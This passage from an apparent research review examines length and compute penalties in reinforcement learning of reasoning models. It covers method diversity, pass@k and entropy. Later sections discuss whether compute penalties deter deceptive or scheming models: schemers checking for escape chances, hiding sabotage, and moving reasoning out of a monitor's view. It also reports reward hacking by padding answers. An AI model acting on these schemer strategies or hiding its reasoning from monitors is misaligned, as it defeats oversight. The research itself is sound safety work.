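A mild penalty therefore evens out the mix, and a strong one nearly eliminates the long method. The mix is most even at a gap of 0.14. At 0.28 it is as lopsided as it was at the start, but it favours the short method instead of the long one. At larger gaps it is more lopsided than it was at the start.

The benefit depends on the short method starting out rarer than the long one. If the starting probabilities were 0.4 for the short method and 0.1 for the long one, any penalty would narrow the mix, and a gap of 0.15 would raise the short method's share from 80% to 95%. The short method is more likely to start out rarer in a wordy reasoning model than in a model that is already concise.

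It also depends on the reward gap relative to the KL weight, which in practice is often tiny or zero. Arora and Zanette used 0.001. With exactly two correct rollouts, their rule at a strength of 0.2 creates a reward gap of 0.09, so the factor would be $e^{90}$, or about $10^{39}$. The ideal model would drop the longer method almost as completely as it would with no KL penalty. Their training ran for only 100 steps, which probably did more than the KL penalty to preserve long solutions.

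The same method can also be written out in many ways, and the penalty favours the shorter ones. If the longer method in the example took 800 tokens instead of 2,000, the short method's share at the highest penalty in the table would fall from 99% to 45%. A model that learns to write out a method in fewer tokens can therefore keep using it at a penalty that would otherwise eliminate it.

### Narrowing without a length penalty

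Training on correctness alone can also narrow the mix of methods, because real training approaches the optimum gradually. In a simplified model, each method has a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each training step changes a method's score in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. In the two-method example the average is 0.5, so the long method's score rises by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 units and the short method's by 0.05. By the time accuracy reaches 90%, the short method's share of correct outputs has fallen from 20% to about 9%.

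Sampling adds to this narrowing. If a method has probability 0.1, a group of eight rollouts has a 43% chance of not including it, and training can't directly reinforce a method that is absent. A mild length penalty would at first counteract this kind of narrowing, because it favours the method that is becoming less common.

Researchers usually look for narrowing with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples solves the problem. If a model solves a question with probability $s$, its pass@k on that question is:

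$$1-(1-s)^k$$

Average accuracy and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one question 50% of the time and another 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. Its average accuracy rises from 27.5% to 47.5%, but its pass@64 falls from 98% to 50%.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues looked for this pattern by sampling up to 8,192 answers to each question, before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Out of 3,404 questions, ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained 48 that its starting model had never solved and lost 175 that its starting model had solved at least once. Losses exceeded gains for all eight trained models, though the margin was often small. One 14B model lost 23 questions and gained 8.

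An earlier version of ProRL shows how single-attempt accuracy can hide the loss. On a task about counting animals' legs, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts per question, the starting model solved 40% of the questions and the trained model only 30%. Training had the opposite effect on some other tasks. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, single-attempt accuracy rose from 12% to 96%, and both models solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts.

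Narrowing can also increase as training continues. When Wu, Xuan and colleagues trained the 1.5B DeepSeek model for 300 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the share of a set of olympiad problems it solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. By contrast, fine-tuning a different model on worked solutions mostly widened its coverage. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, that model solved 63.2% within 256 attempts before either kind of training, 66.9% after fine-tuning and 55.2% after DAPO. With one attempt, it solved 36.0% after fine-tuning and 40.8% after DAPO.

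These tests measure how many questions a model can solve, so a model could lose four of its five methods for every question without changing its pass@k. At very large $k$, lucky guesses can also raise the score. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so if only a tenth of 8,192 samples were random guesses in that range, at least one would be right 56% of the time. Training that concentrates a model's answers removes such guesses, which lowers pass@k even if the model keeps all its methods.

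Training can narrow a model even without a length penalty, so a test of the penalty's effect on variety also needs an unpenalised run for comparison. That run must not push responses to become shorter or longer, but Arora and Zanette's original control made them shorter. In an updated version of their paper, they traced this to the software, which divided each response's loss by its length. When they removed the division, unpenalised training left the length unchanged.

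The results in *The Invisible Leash* aren't a perfectly clean baseline either, because Wu, Xuan and colleagues compared complete training recipes without isolating their parts, and such recipes often limit rollout length.

### Several attempts from a compressed model

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, trained six Qwen3 models under a hard length limit and reported both average accuracy and pass@8. They chose a limit to suit each model, such as 8,000 tokens for the smallest. They used 24 rollouts per problem, on maths problems that a small model solved more than half the time. The table gives results on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with pass@8 converted to the number of problems solved at least once in eight samples.

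| Model | Average accuracy, before and after | Problems solved in eight samples, before and after | Average tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 13.3%, 24.6% | 8, 11 | 14,900, 8,900 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.0%, 38.8% | 18, 18 | 17,700, 11,200 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 45.4%, 46.7% | 20, 21 | 9,100, 4,800 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 75.8%, 76.3% | 27, 26 | 20,900, 16,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.8%, 67.1% | 26, 25 | 17,900, 12,800 |
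| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 60.8%, 60.8% | 25, 23 | 6,900, 5,100 |

Average accuracy rose for five models and stayed level for the sixth. Pass@8 rose for two models, stayed level for one and fell for the three with the highest initial accuracy. Narrowing would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight samples, so a change of one or two problems could easily be luck. Across all six models, the pass@8 total was 124 problems both before and after training.

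Eight samples are also too few to show much about rare methods. The DLER model trained under a 4,000-token limit scored lower than its starting model at 16 attempts and matched it only at 256, which suggests that some solutions had become rarer without disappearing. Both comparisons use the model before training as the baseline, so they can't separate the effect of the limit from the narrowing that reinforcement learning causes by itself.

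In another experiment in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Xu and colleagues increased the number of rollouts per problem for the 1.5B DeepSeek model. Average accuracy improved clearly on several benchmarks, while pass@8 often stayed flat or rose only slightly. They conclude that extra rollouts make the model more reliable on problems it can already solve but don't help it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

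They also tested whether models trained to be brief could still benefit from a higher token limit. When they capped test outputs at 2,000 tokens, the model trained under the Kimi rule scored higher than those trained under the other rules. With a 32,000-token limit, its accuracy stagnated or collapsed as training went on. Under Laser, which gives correct answers a bonus for staying below a target length, accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell at first and then recovered. Raising the limit after training therefore doesn't always restore the accuracy a model had before. Average accuracy doesn't show whether the Kimi-trained model lost particular methods or became worse at all of them.

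How training treats long correct answers seems to matter. When Wu, Xu and colleagues left these answers out of the update instead of scoring them 0, the model wrote somewhat longer outputs and was more accurate than under the ordinary hard limit. Some long solutions may be worth keeping, but longer outputs could also have raised accuracy without making the solutions more varied.

### Entropy is a poor count of methods

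Entropy is easier to record than pass@k, but it can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the number of methods. Wu, Xuan and colleagues measured two kinds of entropy on five maths benchmarks. Token entropy is the model's average uncertainty about the next token, and answer entropy is the spread of its final answers over 32 samples.

In ProRL, training raised token entropy from 0.44 to 0.52 and lowered answer entropy from 1.30 to 0.66. Skywork-OR1-7B and AceReason-7B started from the same 7B model, but Skywork-OR1-7B had lower token entropy (0.16 against 0.23) and slightly higher answer entropy (0.54 against 0.50). Higher token entropy therefore doesn't imply more varied answers, and neither measure counts the different methods a model uses to reach an answer.

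Answers can become more concentrated even when outputs get longer. In a 32B model trained with DAPO, average output rose from 1,426 tokens to 4,989, and answer entropy fell by more than half. In ProRL, average output fell from 10,422 tokens to 6,479, and answer entropy roughly halved.

A model that has stopped reasoning can have high token entropy, which on its own would look like wide exploration. In one run, Wu, Xu and colleagues excluded every wrong answer from the updates. The remaining rollouts were all correct and scored 1 if short and 0 if long, so the reward depended only on length and nothing discouraged short wrong answers. After about 400 steps, entropy rose sharply, output length collapsed, and the model stopped reasoning.

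With an ordinary hard limit, entropy fell as outputs shrank from about 6,000 tokens to 2,000, then rose again once length had settled and accuracy was recovering. The rise could come from new methods or from new wordings of old ones.

None of these experiments counts methods directly, so pass@k and entropy offer only indirect evidence about whether a length penalty removes methods. A direct count would require matched models trained at several penalty strengths, including zero, and a few hundred solutions from each model to the same questions. Judges could group the correct solutions by their main idea and compare how many groups each model used. In programming, for example, they could put sorting a list and building a lookup table in different groups even if both programs passed every test.

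### Backtracking as a method or a repetition

A model can also lose variety within a single output if it switches approaches less often. Penalised models backtrack less by some counts. In Xiang and colleagues' model, for example, words that signal backtracking became rarer even per token.

Whether that is a loss depends on what the backtracking did. The original 7B DeepSeek model's page of text on 1 + 1 contains several different methods, but the model reached the answer 2 within the first few lines and never changed it. A penalty that removes such passages removes methods from the text, but the model can still reach the same correct answers.

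A check that catches mistakes can improve accuracy enough to justify its length. Suppose a model's first attempt at a hard question is right 70% of the time. When the attempt is wrong, the model detects the error in 60% of cases and tries again, with the same 70% chance of being right. If it never abandons a right answer, checking raises its accuracy to 82.6%. On an easy question where the first attempt is right 99% of the time, the same check raises accuracy only to 99.6%. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and the penalty for the check's tokens is 0.05, the check is worth doing on the hard question but not on the easy one. A well-trained model would therefore backtrack less overall but still backtrack where it helps. A total count of words like "wait" can't show whether a model does this.

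Khullar and Panda, in *Reasoning Models Reason Inefficiently*, find that backtracking can help a model reach the right answer, but that reasoning text contains more than the task needs and so can be compressed or reorganised.

*The Art of Efficient Reasoning* gives two sample outputs that show different kinds of shortening. A model trained with the paper's recommended method mostly cut wording. It dropped fillers such as "Hmm", stopped restating the question, and put its formulas directly into the calculation. A model trained only on hard problems wrote much shorter outputs and omitted its double-checking, which removed a chance to correct mistakes. These are individual examples, so they don't show how common either change is.

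Researchers could learn more by stopping the model just before and just after each backtrack and asking for its current answer. If the answer usually stays the same, the penalty is mainly cutting repetition, but if wrong answers often become right, it is cutting reasoning that helps solve the problem.

### Separately trained models

Even if a penalty reduces the number of methods each model uses, separately trained models may still settle on different ones. If two methods are about equally short, chance early in training could determine which one each model keeps.

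In the updated version of their paper, Arora and Zanette repeated every setting with three random seeds, which provides some evidence on variation between training runs. The table shows average accuracy and the reported spread across seeds, in percentage points.

| Penalty strength | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.9 ± 0.8 | 84.0 ± 0.4 | 92.6 ± 0.2 | 92.7 ± 0.5 |
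| 0.05 | 85.4 ± 1.2 | 83.5 ± 0.9 | 90.7 ± 1.1 | 91.2 ± 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 84.0 ± 1.0 | 81.9 ± 1.0 | 90.3 ± 0.8 | 91.0 ± 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 78.4 ± 2.3 | 79.0 ± 2.5 | 87.2 ± 1.8 | 89.1 ± 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 73.0 ± 3.6 | 74.9 ± 0.9 | 83.6 ± 0.7 | 84.4 ± 2.0 |

A classical regulariser should make separately trained models more alike, but on GSM8K and MATH-500 the spread in accuracy was larger with a penalty in 15 of 16 cases. These cases aren't independent, because the same models were tested on both benchmarks, and three runs give a very imprecise estimate of spread. Accuracy also has less room to vary when it is close to 100%. The other three benchmarks show no consistent pattern. On a set of logic puzzles, for instance, the 1.5B model's spread fell from 9.2 points without a penalty to 1.6 at the highest strength, as its accuracy dropped from 39% to 24%.

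With the penalty, output length also varied more between runs relative to its average. On GSM8K, the unpenalised 7B models averaged 1,271 tokens with a spread of 72 (about 6%). At a penalty strength of 0.1, they averaged 528 tokens with a spread of 178 (about 34%). The same penalty strength can shorten outputs by quite different amounts depending on the seed.

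## Cost terms as a control on model behaviour

Because of this variation between seeds, a developer can't be sure how strongly a cost term will affect a model's behaviour. A more basic problem is that the term usually penalises the number of tokens the model writes, which is related to how much work the model does but leaves out a good deal of it.

### What a token price leaves out

A standard transformer passes every token through the same stack of layers, so a filler word takes about as much computation as the final answer, apart from attention to earlier text. The penalty depends on the number of output tokens, regardless of how much each one contributes to solving the problem. It excludes the prompt, which the model also has to process. On the plot-hole task, for example, the penalty cut the average output from 115 tokens to 17, but the model still had to read a story of about 900 tokens,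 so the total number of tokens processed fell by only about 10%.

Only a limited amount of reasoning can move from the written text into the computation behind each token. A model's layers run one after another, so a 40-layer model has only 40 layers' worth of sequential steps before it outputs a token. A calculation with 500 dependent steps won't fit unless the model finds a shortcut. A token penalty therefore restricts long calculations more reliably than short thoughts, such as recognising that a question looks like a test, which might take only part of a single forward pass.

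The length of a tool call doesn't limit how much compute it uses. A 40-token request can make a second model generate 10,000 tokens of reasoning, but a penalty based only on the first model's output counts just the 40. A fixed penalty per call helps only partly, because one call can use any amount of compute. Penalizing total processor time would include the tools' work, but the reward would then depend on how fast the tools happened to run.

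Most length penalties score one response at a time, so a model can also save tokens by stopping early and leaving the rest of the work until the user asks for it. The refactoring model that left out unedited methods did something similar. A user who needed the whole file would have had to ask again, and the two responses together might have been longer than a single complete response.

### A price that offsets a biased reward

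A length penalty can also correct a fault in the rest of the reward. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models on 36,125 prompts from ordinary conversations, together with maths and science problems that had reference answers. A reward model scored each answer to a conversation prompt from −5 to 5.

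Without a length penalty, the answers to conversation prompts grew rapidly while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length. Zeng and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, raising the score by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task better. The flaw was probably that reward models tend to prefer long replies.

Simple algebra shows how a penalty can help. Suppose the reward model's score is the answer's real quality $q$ plus a bonus $b$ for each of its $n$ tokens. With a penalty of $\alpha$ per token, the reward becomes:

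$$R = q + (b-\alpha)\,n$$

If $\alpha$ equals $b$, the length terms cancel and training rewards quality alone. If $\alpha$ is smaller, training still favours padding, and if it is larger, training favours answers that are too short. Nobody knows $b$, and it probably varies between kinds of question, so a developer can only hope to cancel most of the bias.

The penalty in this experiment has two parts. The first starts when the answer is more than 512 tokens longer than the reasoning and reaches its maximum of 1 when the difference is 2,048 tokens. The second applies to answers longer than 1,024 tokens, at 0.00025 for every token in the answer, and stays at 1 once the answer passes 4,096 tokens. The reward subtracts twice the sum of the two.

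A 3,000-token answer after 500 tokens of reasoning therefore loses 2 × (1 + 0.75) = 3.5 points, while the same answer after 2,800 tokens of reasoning loses 1.5. This rule does not penalise reasoning, and longer reasoning can even reduce the penalty, whereas most length penalties are meant to shorten reasoning.

With the penalty, the reasoning and the answers got longer together, but the answers stayed shorter than in the run without it. Zeng and colleagues compare only the lengths in these two runs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty made the answers better.

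The penalty also failed when Zeng and colleagues trained on conversation prompts alone. After about 50 steps, the reasoning and the answers both lengthened sharply, and they stopped the run at around step 150. The formula allows this because a model that pads its reasoning along with its answer avoids the first part of the penalty. Once the answer is past 4,096 tokens, further tokens add no penalty, so the model loses at most 2 points on a ten-point scale. Adding the maths and science problems made the growth gradual, perhaps because padding doesn't raise the score when a program checks the answer.

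These details are available because Tencent published the formula and its settings. The formulas for Kimi k1.5 and Apriel-Reasoner are also public. An outsider would learn much less from being told only that a developer penalised length, since that could describe either Tencent's rule, which encourages longer reasoning, or Kimi's, which discourages it.

To predict the effect on behaviour, an outsider needs to know which tokens the penalty counts, how large it is relative to the rest of the reward, whether the algorithm divides advantages by their standard deviation, and how the same training turned out without the penalty. Tencent's paper reports the first two and names the algorithm, but it gives only lengths for the run without a penalty.

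### Deception as extra work

Some researchers have hoped that penalizing computation could also select against models that deceive their trainers. Such a model would have its own goal and behave well in training only because that serves the goal. It would have to reason about why it should behave well, a step that a model that simply does the task can skip.

The idea of favouring fast computations comes from the theory of prediction. Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting data by considering every program that could have produced it, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. His method ignores how long the programs take to run. *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) proposed a measure based on the fastest way to compute the data. It assumes that data which no method can compute within time $t$ have a total probability of at most about $1/t$.

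*The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a procedure that produces these probabilities. A randomly generated program starts with a time limit of one instruction. Each time it goes over the limit, a coin is tossed. Heads doubles the limit, and tails stops the program. Leaving aside an adjustment for the program's length, running for 1,024 instructions takes ten heads in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Schmidhuber made the assumption because he reasoned that a machine generating the observed world would itself have limited resources, not because he was trying to make AI systems safe.

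The speed prior is too slow to compute for training a large model, and a length penalty is at best a crude substitute for it. Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016) show in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* that even their own variant takes doubly exponential time to compute.

The safety question comes from Christiano (2018), who asked in *Open question* whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a daemon. A circuit is a fixed network of logic gates, and its size measures the computation it needs. A daemon is his term for a program that pursues its own goal and predicts well because only good predictors survive the search that finds it. Someone searching for an algorithm that has made good predictions in the past might find a daemon, which might give predictions that serve its own goal instead under different conditions.

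His intuition was that it could not. Suppose a circuit has a million gates, and 5,000 of them compute whether to predict well. Replacing those gates with a constant "yes" gives a circuit of 995,000 gates that predicts equally well and can never switch to "no", so the original was not the smallest.

This argument isn't a proof, because the reasoning about whether to cooperate might be too entangled with the rest of the circuit to remove. That reasoning might also be encrypted, and then no efficient procedure could turn the daemon into the smaller circuit, even if that circuit exists. Christiano also thought the question mattered mainly as practice for harder ones, since realistic training strongly favours simple programs as well as fast ones.

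The intuition also covers only one kind of bad goal. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that evolution gave people direct desires for things like food and friendship, rather than making them calculate how to leave the most descendants. These desires save computation but can mislead people in a new environment. Christiano agreed that his argument plausibly applies only to daemons that reason from a separate goal back to the task. A model that has learned to please its raters does no such reasoning, so a penalty on computation does not push it to change.

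### When the fastest solution is a search

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Evan Hubinger argued that even the smallest circuit could behave deceptively. He considered tasks such as classifying an image given labelled examples. With enough such tasks, storing every answer takes more gates than learning from the examples, so the smallest circuit would contain a learning procedure that searches for a suitable program for each task and runs it.

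Suppose this search finds a deceptive program on at least one task. If the tasks are combined into one large task, the smallest circuit for the combined task still contains the same search, so it still runs the deceptive program. The penalty applies to the whole circuit, including the search, so it can favour a quick search that finds a slower program. For example, a quick search might take 1,000 steps to find a deceptive program that runs in 50, while a more careful search takes 3,000 steps to find an honest program that runs in 40. The quick search and its deceptive program take 1,050 steps in total, compared with 3,040 for the careful search and its honest program, so they incur the lower penalty.

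One commenter objected that the search is itself extra work. In the commenter's view, people use machine learning because they don't know how to write the direct solution, which would be faster. Hubinger replied that some sets of tasks are too varied for stored answers. He gave the example of minimising an arbitrary convex function, where following the slope downhill is hard to beat. The commenter accepted that a table of answers wouldn't work, but still expected a collection of good heuristics to be faster than a general search.

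Another commenter noticed that the proof doesn't use any property specific to deception. It would apply equally to any other behaviour the search might produce, so the argument depends on whether tasks with the assumed properties exist. Hubinger presents his result as conditional and concludes that a penalty on computation can't guarantee safety by itself but might still be part of a solution.

A language model can create a similar problem without an internal search, because an agent might write or train another program to do its job. A penalty on the agent's tokens encourages it to use few tokens in finding such a program, but doesn't apply to what the program does afterwards.

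### How much the extra reasoning costs

Even if deception always takes extra work, the amount may be too small to influence training. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to estimate this amount for schemers, which are models that perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later.

A schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal. It also has to keep checking whether it could escape human control, which takes more effort if developers set traps that look like chances to escape. If it also sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it must hide the sabotage and keep its cover stories consistent. Carlsmith thinks the first step is probably easy for a capable model and the sabotage much harder, though a schemer can avoid that extra work by not sabotaging anything while it waits.

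For a rough figure, he imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can take up to 10,000 sequential steps on each input. If a schemer takes ten steps to decide to do well in training, it uses 0.1% of the available computation. Schemers might also have an advantage, because their goals could be simpler to represent, but he estimates that a simpler goal would save at most 0.0001% of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. He therefore guesses that the extra reasoning hurts schemers more than a simpler goal helps them, though comparing the two percentages assumes that training is about equally sensitive to both.

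Carlsmith calls the calculation hazy and says both effects could be too small to notice. The size of a model's scratchpad, or how early its developers stop training, could easily matter more. A model with some form of memory might store its conclusion instead of working it out again. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model that has goals, understands its situation, and was trained by standard methods on varied long tasks.

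A similar calculation applies to a length penalty if the model writes the reasoning down. Suppose it writes 20 tokens of such reasoning per response, and the penalty is 0.08 per thousand tokens. Each response then loses 0.0016 of reward. If the model answers half the questions correctly, the rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.5. The average difference would equal one standard error after about 200,000 responses with the extra reasoning and as many without it. Arora and Zanette's runs used about 26,000 rollouts in total.

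The penalty would have more influence on questions that the model always gets right, because the rewards for those responses differ only by length. If the lengths have a standard deviation of 500 tokens, a 20-token difference between responses with and without written scheming equals one standard error with about 1,250 responses of each kind. Any pressure against written scheming would therefore come mostly from easy questions.

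A length penalty doesn't apply to reasoning inside the network. In Carlsmith's example, the ten steps happen during a single pass through the layers. The architecture fixes the amount of computation in that pass, so leaving out the ten steps doesn't shorten the response. The model might do slightly better if it used those steps for the task, but the gain would come from accuracy, not from the penalty. If a model can reason about deception either in writing or internally, penalising length might remove only the written reasoning, which is the kind a monitor could detect.

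The argument may also depend on how deception arises. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) distinguishes two routes. In the first, training settles on a deceptive program because such programs have very simple goals. The post argues that a well-tuned speed prior could largely prevent this. In the second, a model picks up a poor goal early in training, later understands its situation, and then acts to protect that goal. A compute penalty would then have to change a model that is already resisting change.

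Carlsmith mentions several ways to make scheming harder, including time pressure, more convincing traps, and making models plan in a readable scratchpad. A length penalty fits poorly with the scratchpad because it discourages models from writing their plans down. He notes that some of these measures come close to using less capable models.

### Quick rules and general rules

The fastest method that does well in training may generalise badly. Suppose the training questions are multiplications of numbers up to 12. Looking up the answer in a table takes one step, while long multiplication takes several. Both methods always answer the training questions correctly, so a penalty on computation favours the table, even though it can't answer 13 × 17.

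*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviews this objection and replies that standard training already favours simple solutions. A large table is not simple, so a model might keep the general method under a modest compute penalty. Colognese (2022), in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, suggests also testing for generalisation during training with questions from several distributions.

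These replies work best when the penalty is weak, but the argument that it discourages deception depends on a strong one. Replacing a 2,000-token method with a 20-token memorised answer saves 1,980 tokens, whereas removing 20 tokens of deceptive reasoning saves only 20. With a fixed penalty per token, the replacement improves the reward 99 times as much, provided the memorised answer is correct on the training questions. A penalty strong enough to remove the deceptive reasoning would therefore also strongly favour memorised answers. Training on fresh questions reduces the problem, since the model can't have memorised their answers, but the model can still learn shortcuts that work on that kind of question.

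### A price, a limit or a constraint

The form of a compute penalty affects how much unnecessary work it discourages. Colognese distinguishes a limit on the computation for any one task from a penalty on average computation. Suppose four tasks need 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. Under a hard limit of 4,000 tokens per task, a model can pad every response to the limit, writing 6,000 unnecessary tokens in total, without losing any reward. With a penalty of 0.08 per thousand tokens, the same padding reduces total reward by 0.48.

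A hard limit has the advantage that software can keep enforcing it after training, so if the limit is 4,000 tokens, no response can be longer. A length penalty only trains the model to tend toward shorter responses, and a user's prompt or an unfamiliar task may still lead it to write more.

A fixed penalty per token lets the developer choose how much an extra token must improve accuracy to be worth writing. At a penalty of 0.08 per thousand tokens, another 1,000 tokens are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 8 percentage points. The developer can't choose the resulting length in advance, whereas a self-adjusting constraint such as LEASH targets the average length and varies the penalty strength.

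That can strengthen the penalty when the training questions become harder, which is when extra tokens are most likely to help. Suppose harder questions raise the average length to 6,000 tokens when the target is 4,000. With a step size of 0.005, LEASH adds 0.0025 to the penalty strength after every update, so a strength of 0.1 doubles in 40 updates.

The penalty's strength was also a poor guide to its effect. When Li and colleagues trained the 1.5B DeepSeek model with a target of 4,000 tokens, the strength peaked around step 150 and was close to zero by step 450. But the penalty had already changed how the model wrote, and the average training response settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the target. Once short responses were earning the reward for correctness, nothing in the reward favoured longer ones.

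Comparisons of accuracy don't clearly favour one kind of control. On maths, LEASH was clearly more accurate than a constant penalty on the 1.5B model, but only barely on the 4B model with the tighter target. Li and colleagues retested the 1.5B model that Hou and colleagues had trained with successively lower hard limits. It was about as accurate as the constant-penalty model (31.4% against 31.5%) and used fewer tokens (5,369 against 6,635), but the two models were trained on different data.

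On the unfamiliar benchmarks, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which method scored higher for the 4B model depended on the target length. With a target of 12,000 tokens, the constant penalty averaged 71.2% and LEASH 70.4%. With a target of 8,000, the constant penalty averaged 67.5% and LEASH 69.3%. The paper's text attributes a gain of 1.3 points at the higher target to LEASH, but its table lists that gain under the constant penalty.

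LEASH also needs some tuning. Li and colleagues used a step size ten times larger for the 4B model's 8,000-token target than in their other two settings, although they say one default works across models and tasks, so users need to choose only the target.

### Useful checks and wasted ones

None of these controls distinguishes a useful check from filler of the same length. Two equally long correct responses receive the same reward, even if one spends 300 tokens testing its answer and the other spends 300 tokens restating the question. Training can favour checking over restating only if checking makes correct answers more common over many rollouts.

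A length penalty may discourage a useful check because the check's benefit is too small to show up in training or is smaller than the penalty on its tokens. At 0.08 per thousand tokens, a 100-token check lowers the reward by 0.008. If a correct answer is rewarded with 1 and the check corrects a wrong answer in one rollout out of 200, it raises the average reward by only 0.005, so training discourages it. That may be sensible for maths homework, but the same habit would be worth far more than 100 tokens if it stopped an agent from deleting a customer's database once in every 200 jobs. Every mistake in training loses the same amount of reward, so the penalty is balanced against a lost mark on a maths problem, however much harm a mistake would do in use.

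Some checks earn no reward in training. If none of the maths problems contain a dangerous command or a misleading instruction, looking for one only adds tokens. A developer could add examples where such checks matter, but would have to anticipate the danger.

Word counts suggest that a length penalty can reduce checking roughly in proportion to response length. As Li and colleagues trained the 1.5B model, its average response on two AIME exams fell from 16,900 tokens to 6,200, and the count of words and phrases such as "wait" and "double-check" fell from 9.38 to 3.69. They conclude that the model dropped excessive checking and kept what was necessary. However, if the counts are per response, the rate hardly changed, from 0.56 to 0.60 per thousand tokens. Planning words such as "first" and "step" fell from 30.5 to 9.2, a slightly larger percentage drop than that in length.

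Word counts like these can't show whether the lost checks were useful. A reward that favoured useful checks would need information that a token count doesn't contain, such as whether a check changed the answer and how much harm the mistake would have done.
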